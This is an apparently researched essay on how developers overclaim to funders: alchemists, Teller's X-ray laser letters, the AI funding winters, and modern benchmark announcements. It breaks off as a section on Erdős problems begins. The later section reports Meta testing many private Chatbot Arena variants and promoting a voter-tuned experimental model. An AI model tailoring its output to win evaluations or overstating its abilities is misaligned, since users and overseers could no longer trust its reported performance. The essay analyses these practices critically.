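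Punishment was not automatic either, because it depended heavily on whether the alchemist still had the patron's trust. In a review of *Anna Zieglerin and the Lion's Blood*, Räisänen-Schröder (2023) thinks the Wolfenbüttel group's fate was more or less settled once they had lost that trust. An alchemist therefore had reason to work to keep the prince's favour.

Finally, the verdicts protected alchemy itself, because if Honauer was a fraud, his failure proved nothing about the next alchemist. Germans called a condemned alchemist a *Betrüger*, or fraud, a word they applied to those who had failed whether or not they had meant to deceive. The label was useful to both alchemists and princes. Alchemists denounced rivals as frauds to explain why other people's processes had failed and theirs would not. Popper (2009), reviewing *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire*, points out that princes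 had staked their own money and credit on these projects. A prince looked better if a criminal had cheated him than if he had believed in something impossible.

Suppose a prince thinks there is an even chance that gold-making is possible and that, if it is, each alchemist he hires has a one-in-five chance of managing it. Success would be worth 100 times the cost of an attempt. After ten failures, he should think it about 10% likely that gold-making is possible, which gives the next attempt a 2% chance. That is still worth paying for, and he should give up only after 14 failures. Now suppose he also believes that half of all alchemists are frauds who could never succeed. Each failure is then weaker evidence that gold-making is impossible, so his suspicion of fraud should make him persist longer, until the 21st failure.

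### Teller's letters

The X-ray laser would have been a single-use weapon. A nuclear bomb would carry thin metal rods, each aimed at a different enemy missile (see the artist's drawing in Hecht, *The History of the X-ray Laser*). The bomb's X-rays would make the rods emit powerful beams in the instant before the explosion destroyed them. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California that Teller had helped to found, first tested the idea underground in 1978, but their instruments failed. A second test, in 1980, gave the first promising results. The laser became more important in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a research programme on shooting down missiles.

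On 16 December 1983 an underground test seemed to show that the laser worked. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared this letter and others with the laboratory's records in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

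Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the work, drafted a correction within a week. He wanted to describe the agreement as "solid qualitative", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open, that nobody had established a military use for the laser and that it was not ready for engineering. Teller later explained that, as a theoretical physicist, he considered the scientific question answered once somebody had shown that such a laser could work at all, and regarded the rest as engineering.

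The test was less conclusive than it looked. The instruments measured the beam by how brightly it lit up beryllium reflectors. George Maenchen, a physicist at Livermore, soon warned that the bomb could also make the reflectors glow by heating them, and that nobody had calibrated them to distinguish that glow from the one the beam produced. In August 1984, scientists at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, used a different method of measurement to test a laser and found little or no sign that it worked.

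By the end of 1984 Teller was promising a much more powerful weapon, Super-Excalibur. Its beam would be far brighter than the goal set for the original design, Excalibur, and it could aim at many more targets. On 28 December he wrote about it to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that one device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, if they came into its field of view. He told McFarlane that, with moderate support and "considerable luck", Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years. It still existed mainly in calculations, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

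Woodruff drafted another correction, this time to Nitze. He wrote that at current funding, even the original Excalibur would not reach its goal before the end of the century. It could reach that goal in the foreseeable future with about $150 million a year for several years, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He thought a device like the one Teller had described was "not impossible, but very unlikely."

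### The corrections that nobody sent

Neither letter left the laboratory. Its director, Roger Batzel, told GAO that he had preferred Woodruff not to send them. Woodruff later filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, he wrote that Batzel had known of the misleading statements and had refused to correct them or let Woodruff correct them.

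Batzel had his reasons. He expected Keyworth to discount what he read, because Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the laser and knew Teller as a "technical optimist". Nothing in the later letters violated the laws of physics, and they contained many qualifications. Batzel told GAO that he had no quarrel with Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze, but objected to Woodruff discussing money with someone outside the normal budget process. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

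The first of these reasons holds up fairly well for Keyworth, who turned out to be sceptical. It is much weaker for Nitze and McFarlane, who were not physicists. Woodruff met Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He never discussed the laser with McFarlane. When Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, briefed the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, William Casey, that April, Woodruff could not get a meeting to give his own view. Wood's figures came from test results that the laboratory found to be wrong and corrected in the summer.

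Woodruff's official position also made it harder for him to correct Teller. Batzel held that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist, but that only the director could speak for the laboratory. Teller no longer ran anything at Livermore, so he could present a sweeping claim as a personal opinion. A correction from Woodruff, as head of the programme, would have looked like the laboratory contradicting its most famous member.

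Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985, saying that staying would lend his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He complained that Batzel then reduced him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he receive no assignments that would make him visible. The university's spokesman quoted an official calling the dispute "a valid difference of opinion" between optimists and a more conservative scientist.

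Some people in the White House had doubts even without Woodruff's letters. Teller was due to see Reagan on 11 June 1985, and in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, Keyworth (1985) told the chief of staff, Donald Regan, that he feared Teller would dwell on tentative results. Keyworth called some of Wood's claims "rather startling" and noted that the weapon's feasibility was uncertain. He added that the White House had deliberately given the weapon little publicity, partly because it was nuclear and would be more useful for attack than for defence.

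Despite his doubts, Keyworth did not recommend stopping the work. He expected Teller to ask for $50–80 million for underground tests the following year, and thought the Department of Energy could and should find the money, as a "hedge" against a Soviet breakthrough. In his diary that day, Reagan wrote that Teller had reported on missile defence and that Congress was cutting research funds at a critical moment. He did not mention any doubts about the laser, but no minutes survive to show whether anyone raised them at the meeting.

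### What the General Accounting Office found

GAO's investigation complicates the story that one manager was honest while two colleagues oversold the X-ray laser. Its staff found that most of the statements Woodruff objected to were similar to ones that he and other managers had made through official channels.

The comparison most weakens Woodruff's complaint about the first letter. Three weeks after Teller wrote to Keyworth, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials his own memorandum. He wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, a phrase at least as strong as Teller's. He was more cautious about the third and wrote that nobody could judge the laser's potential as a weapon without more data.

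The laboratory's forecasts for Excalibur were also close to Teller's. In June 1982 the programme's leader gave a White House panel a date for reaching the brightness goal. By February 1983 the date had slipped by a few years, but it still fell within the period that Teller later gave Nitze. These forecasts assumed more funding than the programme received. Such forecasts are hard to refute, because the forecasters can blame the shortfall in funding.

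For Super-Excalibur, however, GAO found no official date for achieving the brightness goal, although officials began to mention that goal shortly after Teller's December letters. GAO did not check the records for anything like the desk-sized weapon, because the concept was so theoretical. When a congressional committee asked Batzel in 1986 whether any quantitative data supported the claim of such a weapon, he said there were none, and he later told GAO that no data refuted it either. GAO also cited no official statement that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff's successor, George Miller, said that it had not been ready in 1983 and still was not.

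Two reviewers for the Department of Energy had already investigated in 1987. They concluded that Teller and Wood were optimists who had spoken for themselves. The officials who had heard Teller and Wood said they did not feel misled, and that other experts had made similar pitches for visionary technologies. One reviewer thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if it had included more of Woodruff's views in writing.

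GAO checked Teller's statements against the official ones and did not try to establish whether either set was right. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, the two sets would match and both would be wrong. The Livermore scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller's statements were. Most of those who gave an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was only conceivable or not impossible within a few years, rather than likely.

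In March 1989 Representative Pete Stark of California called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused. In a reply quoted in The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, it said that some of the scientists might have changed their minds since, but insisted that it had accurately reported what they said at the time. According to The Scientist's summary, GAO concluded that Teller's letters were not unwarranted when he wrote them, which goes further than the 1988 report, where GAO declined to judge. A second *National Lab Briefs* reported that another House committee was looking into claims that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair. The committee's staff accused the university's lawyers of obstructing them, which the university denied.

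### Yes men

The laboratory's staff may have been telling their superiors what they wanted to hear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how ordinary rewards can produce this behaviour even when the superior is not vain. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and hires a worker who can estimate it more accurately if he works hard. She cannot observe his effort and will never learn the true answer, so she pays him according to how close his report comes to her own estimate. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best strategy is to study the problem and report what he finds, because both estimates tend to lie near the truth. But if he can pick up hints about her opinion, the same payment rewards him for moving his report towards it.

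Suppose the worker's tests suggest that a weapon would stop 20 missiles, with a standard error of 10. The boss's own estimate typically has an error of 20. The worker hears that she thinks the answer is 50, and this rumour has an error of 10. The report that will probably come closest to her estimate is a weighted average of 20 and 50, with

weight on the rumour = (worker's error² + boss's error²) / (worker's error² + boss's error² + rumour's error²)

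The weight is 500/600, or five sixths, so he reports 45. The boss concludes that an independent expert roughly agrees with her. Even if she knows exactly what he is doing, she cannot undo it, because subtracting her own opinion from his report multiplies any mistake in the rumour by five. The figure she recovers has an error of about 51, far larger than the error in her own guess.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better not to tie pay to performance at all, because it then gets honest reports, though it loses some effort. Hanson objects that, in the model, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the worker had reported, whereas real bosses with yes men usually make their views known. He suggests they do this because their own bosses will judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

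The conditions at Livermore resembled those in the model. Nobody would know for years whether the laser could work as a weapon, so superiors had to judge reports by how plausible they seemed. Before most of the research was done, Reagan had also announced on television that he wanted scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

Teller was not much of a yes man. He kept asking for more even though Keyworth doubted the X-ray laser and the White House was playing it down. A later model fits him better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who wants the patron to choose a good project but doesn't care what the patron would gain by choosing none. When funding nothing is moderately attractive, the adviser recommends whichever project looks better to the patron, even if another would be better for them both. A desk-sized device that could stop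 a whole missile force is easier to sell than years of experiments on whether the beam exists.

The evidence about the staff is ambiguous. They took up Super-Excalibur soon after Teller had written to Washington about it, as the model would predict if they were following his lead. In February 1985 Woodruff told the Department of Energy that the physics might prove more difficult than Excalibur's. In an earlier draft, which he circulated only within the laboratory, he had written that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He seems to have softened the report for his superiors. But he also wrote that the laboratory had been discussing the idea for quite some time, and the official forecasts for Excalibur date from two years before Teller's letters to Nitze and McFarlane. The staff may have shared Teller's hopes, or wanted the same funding.

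Keyworth may be the better example. In the memorandum where he questioned the X-ray laser, he also told Regan that two other Livermore lasers were breakthroughs that could allow Reagan's missile defence to be shown feasible by 1988–89. Two years later, a panel of eminent physicists with access to the secret work concluded that, even in the best case, it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective. Keyworth was sceptical about the X-ray laser, which did not suit the president's plan, but far too hopeful about the two lasers that did. He may have believed both judgements, since a person can lean towards a superior's view without noticing.

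### Secrecy, access and sunk cost

Secrecy made it harder to contradict Teller in public. When a reporter asked Woodruff which claims were false, he replied that the reporter would never know, because the information was "legitimately classified". In the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a reporter describes meeting Teller at San Jose airport in April 1985, two weeks after a secret test of the laser, and finding him eager to share good news about it. A promoter can hint that a test went well without giving the figures a critic would usually need to show that it did not. Even GAO's public report replaces Teller's dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so readers cannot tell exactly how far his forecasts departed from the official ones.

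But secrecy cannot explain why the promise lasted inside the government. Maenchen and the Los Alamos physicists had clearance, and they found the problem with the measurements. Keyworth had clearance too. The programme continued even though people who could see the evidence criticised it.

Teller's direct access to the White House explains more of this. He had been meeting senior staff there since at least November 1983, when Keyworth briefed one of them on what Teller would ask for (*Your Upcoming Meeting with Edward Teller*, 1983). Teller's letters reached people whom Woodruff could approach only with difficulty or not at all. His access also gave him authority over lower-ranking officials. In September 1985, by one account, he arrived during a budget meeting and announced that Reagan had agreed to give the laser another $100 million. The general in charge of missile defence took the money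 from other programmes without checking, since few officials would risk asking the president whether he had agreed.

It is less clear how much Teller's access shaped the president's plans. The journalist Robert Scheer thought Reagan's hopes for a missile shield rested on the X-ray laser as Teller had described it to him in the autumn of 1982. Scheer was replying to *The Whistle Blower*, a letter in which Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, recalled proposals from the late 1960s for missile defence with satellites and lasers that had nothing to do with Teller's device. Keyworth's memorandum suggests that by 1985 the X-ray laser was a sideline in the official programme.

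In both cases, there is little evidence that sunk cost kept the patrons committed. Sunk cost is money already spent that no decision can recover, and a popular explanation for why patrons stay with failing projects is that they spend more because they cannot bear to have wasted it. Duke Julius, however, asked for his money back, and managers at Livermore seem to have worried more about future funding than about past spending. After the calibration problem came to light, Los Alamos suggested a new sensor for the next test, but Livermore declined because a delay of about six months would have had political repercussions. Livermore changed the reflectors instead, and GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) records that the test went ahead without a delay.

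A patron who ignores past spending can also keep paying for a failing project. In the earlier example, a prince who expected success to be worth 100 times the cost of an attempt should have given up after 14 failures. If he had expected 1,000 times the cost, he should have continued until the 24th. A developer can therefore keep a project funded by promising more as the results get worse, as happened when Teller moved from Excalibur to Super-Excalibur. In the December 1985 test with the new reflectors, the measured output was at most a tenth of what theory required. Spending on the laser kept rising until 1987, when it reached $349 million, and Congress stopped the laser's development as a weapon the following year.

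## What failed promises cost a whole field: AI funding from 1954 to the 1990s

A developer that fails to deliver what it promised may lose its own funding and cost other developers theirs. Funders who cannot judge the work in a field tend to judge it by whether earlier promises were kept, so any one developer can damage the credibility that the whole field shares.

Suppose ten laboratories depend on the same ministry, and each can raise its own grant by $3 million by overclaiming. Each time a promise fails some years later, the ministry trusts the field less and cuts the field's total budget by $10 million, or $1 million per laboratory. Overclaiming therefore gains a laboratory $2 million, whatever the others do. But if all ten overclaim, each gains $3 million and loses $10 million, for a net loss of $7 million. A laboratory that stays candid while the other nine overclaim loses even more,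 $9 million.

With these figures, overclaiming pays only if at least four laboratories share the loss. A lone laboratory would bear the whole $10 million, so it would have reason to be careful. But even a lone laboratory could be tempted if the cut came 12 years later. If it discounted future money by 15% a year, it would value the loss at only $1.9 million, less than its gain.

The temptation to overclaim would mostly disappear if the ministry could tell which laboratory had done it and cut only that laboratory's grant. The example also leaves out that overclaiming can help rivals, since an exciting promise can attract money for them too. The field of machine translation gained funding this way at first and lost it later.

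### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian sentences into English. In a front-page New York Times story the next day, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had organised the demonstration with IBM, forecast that machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". He also told journalists that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, although the experiment gave him no basis for the figure. He was more careful about what the machine could already do, saying that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk",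 after the place where the Wright brothers first flew.

*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by John Hutchins, reconstructs how the program worked. The program had a dictionary of 250 words and word endings, and six rules. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and the program chose between them by looking for a code number on a nearby word. For example, the verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes". Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, gave the name Vladimir a code that selected "appears" and the word for "law" a code that selected "constitutes". This worked because Garvin and Dostert had picked the sentences beforehand. None was a question or contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins thinks the program could have translated other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But the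 team had tailored the codes to the sentences on general subjects, which were the ones journalists liked to quote.

The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, then gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Rival groups disliked that Dostert announced research in newspapers, and thought he had shown an unfinished system far too early. Yet the publicity also helped them, and new projects started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that year and at several American and European institutions the next.

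### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the government agencies funding this research had grown worried about its lack of progress, according to Hutchins (2014). They had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) drew on a study in which people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When human editors had corrected the machine's output, the gaps shrank to 11% and 13%. But with editing, Georgetown's machine translations in 1962 had taken slightly longer than human translations and cost more. The committee also asked whether the government needed machine translation. It found about 500 translators looking for work through the employment service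 in Washington, and not one request for a full-time translator. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The 1954 demonstration made later researchers look worse, even though they had taken on a harder problem. ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems, including one based on Georgetown's that mistranslated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and remarked that the 1954 translations were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. The newer systems were translating scientific articles that nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 program had only handled sentences its designers had chosen.

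Before ALPAC's report came out, the academy's reviewers feared that it might also end support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. They asked Pierce for a separate statement, and he recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on the field.

American research on machine translation was already declining before the ALPAC report, which is often blamed for ending it. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. According to Hutchins, the report did end substantial government funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on the problem. Some continued for years, including Wayne State University until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

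Even the amount spent on American machine translation research is uncertain. ALPAC put it at $20 million over ten years, and people have repeated that figure ever since. Hutchins found that it included the committee's own costs, linguistic research with little connection to translation, and large military grants that had partly paid for computer equipment. He estimates that machine translation research itself received $12–13 million.

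### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review and several replies.

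Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that he thought factory automation had brought tangible gains and psychology had benefited from computers. But he found so little progress in the robot work that he doubted whether AI was a single field. He blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as problems get larger. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

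Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 predicting an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He observed that public claims had gone beyond what most AI researchers expected, and that the failure of those claims had added to the majority's embarrassment, much as the candid laboratories in the opening example suffered for promises that others had made.

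Lighthill did much less checking than ALPAC. He ran no tests, and he described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and correspondence. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill listed many researchers he had consulted but cited none of their papers. McCarthy also thought Lighthill's three categories left out what most AI researchers were trying to do. Donald Michie, the most prominent AI researcher at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked hastily and consulted too few experts, especially abroad.

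Other replies were friendlier. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) notes that the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, shared Lighthill's view that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought. He objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software.

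Broken promises may not have been the council's main concern. Agar found that it had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. A history column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, goes further. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* states that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also quotes an earlier study which found that AI's publicity and light teaching duties had made enemies in other departments at Edinburgh.

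The introduction to the online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, but gives no funding figures. Research continued on a smaller scale. In 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill, co-wrote a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. AI soon received a share of the Alvey programme, a large government investment in computing.

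### Strategic Computing

By then governments were afraid of Japan, which had announced an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computer project. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned that America would lose its lead in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with people in the field.

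In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DARPA sold the programme to Congress by promising direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as one of the tests. The plan assumed that existing methods for reasoning, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster. Ten years earlier, Lighthill had given a reason to doubt this when he wrote that in automated theorem proving the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out gains in computer power.

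Some researchers saw the danger. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up its computing effort, start-ups collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". Such a warning is risky for the person who gives it, because the whole field benefits if funders become more realistic, but the speaker may annoy them.

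DARPA's speech recognition work went well, but other parts of the programme disappointed, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle project at the end of 1987. Historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in the column, wrote that DARPA's leaders swept Strategic Computing "under the carpet" and moved on to high-performance computing. That avoided an awkward public reckoning like the one ALPAC had forced on machine translation, but it also made it harder for outsiders to learn which promises had failed and why.

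### Did overclaiming cause the AI winters?

Popular histories describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s, and blame both on exaggerated promises. The case for blaming promises for the first winter is weak. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, prohibited DARPA from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. This would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had kept every promise, because they were used to generous grants with few conditions.

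It is not clear that the field shrank either. A column in Communications of the ACM reports that membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of the society as a whole. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, and the column suggests that people from those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs that shaped how the field remembers the decade. Membership does not measure funding, however, and it can grow while leading laboratories lose their grants.

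Overclaiming probably mattered more in the 1980s, when DARPA had promised Congress specific results and failed to deliver some of them. But the government was cutting budgets anyway, and commercial AI had its own problems. MIT researchers had founded two companies that sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language for AI. That market collapsed in the late 1980s as cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough to run the same programs, so even a vendor that described its machines accurately could have gone out of business.

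Expert systems failed for a different reason. The best-known one, XCON, configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC, which boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most customers could not afford such a staff, and they had bought the software to depend less on experts. DEC's savings may have been real, but sellers overclaimed by leaving out that few buyers could reproduce them.

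Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began with bold and disputed ideas, and university researchers and start-ups promoted them in much the same way as AI. The databases worked for ordinary companies, and their makers thrived. Early enthusiasts for computer graphics also made optimistic predictions, which later results surpassed. Overclaiming alone therefore doesn't seem to ruin a field. AI was vulnerable because its results fell far short of the promises and because it had few other customers when a handful of government sponsors lost interest.

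Funding records show when money stopped, which rules out some explanations. Georgetown's grants, for example, ended three years before ALPAC reported, so the report cannot have ended them. But the records can't tell us what funders would have spent if researchers had promised less, and more modest promises might never have attracted the money. Funding also differed between countries. Communications of the ACM notes that AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the supposed winter. Galanos (2023) urges historians to stop dividing the history of AI into summers and winters.

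### When the sceptics were wrong

Sceptical reviewers also made some wrong forecasts. Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Computers now do both routinely. His evidence supported only the conclusion that the methods of 1972 did not work well enough to justify their cost.

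ALPAC's wording was more careful, because "no immediate or predictable prospect" does not mean never. It was right about the quality of the translations, but it considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian and overlooked what businesses might want. Many readers of the early systems' output had also been satisfied with rough translations that arrived quickly. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes how later researchers built systems that relied on human help, as well as tools for translators, which ALPAC had recommended. The public, however, concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

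Insiders could be as dismissive as outside reviewers. In her widely used 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to reject learning programs that started from random networks, saying that none had met "any degree of success". Descendants of that approach dominate AI today. Lighthill, the outsider, had been more generous, and thought that speculative work on neural networks could produce useful ideas. He also praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from detailed expert knowledge. Feigenbaum had helped build it, and it became a model for the expert systems that later disappointed many buyers.

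A funder can discover a developer's mistakes more easily than a reviewer's. It can see when a promise it funded fails, but unless somebody else pays for the work, it may never learn that a project it rejected would have succeeded. Navlab, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, was a partial exception. DARPA gave up on its own vehicle in 1987, but the Navlab research it had funded became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

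### Checking claims or distrusting a name

Funders did learn something about checking researchers' claims. ALPAC's experiment on translation quality for years influenced how researchers evaluated machine translation, and its first recommendation was to develop practical methods of evaluation. DARPA's stricter rules after 1973 were less useful for checking claims, because they required researchers to explain why their work mattered to the military, not whether it would succeed. A decade later, DARPA itself was promising Congress self-driving vehicles.

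Failed promises made people distrustful more readily than they led people to check claims. Hutchins recalls that for years after ALPAC, an interest in machine translation was almost shameful, whatever kind of system a researcher had in mind. Such distrust harms candid developers too, and an overclaimer can escape it by renaming the product. In the 1980s, promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial label than "artificial intelligence", and patrons wary of AI could end up buying it under the new name.

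## Announcements and benchmark scores, and how easily they can be checked

Lighthill assessed AI in 1973 without running any tests. Today a company that releases a model usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. But the company chooses which tests to report, how many attempts to make, which version of the model to enter and how to word the headline. Any of these choices can make the announcement overstate what the model can do, even if every number is correct.

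### Choosing the test

Two equally good models will each win about half of any large set of benchmarks. A company that runs 20 can truthfully announce that its model beats an equally good rival on about ten. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025) announced three language models and reported that the largest, Behemoth, outperformed three rivals on "several" science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had not released Behemoth, so outsiders could not test it on other benchmarks.

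The choice of test also affects what readers think a company has shown. Meta advertised that Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once. Meta had tested whether Scout could retrieve a detail hidden in a long text and how well it predicted long stretches of computer code. People who give a model a long document usually want it to understand the text as well. The website Fiction.live tested this with questions about complicated stories. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Scout scored 15.6% on texts of about 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed uneven early results on services that had not yet set the models up properly, which may explain part of the gap.

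Independent testers can make a model look worse than it is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first gave Llama 4 models no credit for multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". When it began accepting that wording, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena (now called Arena), ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to turn the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

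*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using data on 2 million of these contests. It found that the site let developers test many versions of a model privately, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten.

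The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, for the reason explained in the first section, but Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much this matters. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

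The researchers also entered the same model twice on the live site under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that this gap was within the margin of error, which was about 21 points for each score. That is correct, since luck alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer exploits that luck when it reports its best score. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant.

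Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the developer releases the winning model and if voters like the same things as customers. Singh and colleagues found some evidence against the second condition. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

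Meta did not meet the first condition. Its announcement credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, the middle-sized model, but invited readers to download a different version. In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. A week after the launch, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

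Ranks exaggerate such differences because many models have nearly equal scores. Even so, switching versions probably helped Meta more than luck did. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

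Singh and several of the other researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers want Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the luck from a score, but they arrive after the launch-day headlines. They also don't show how the other variants did. The blogger Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for avoiding that point.

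### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that had catalogued about 1,100 of them by October 2025. Bloom marks a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it.

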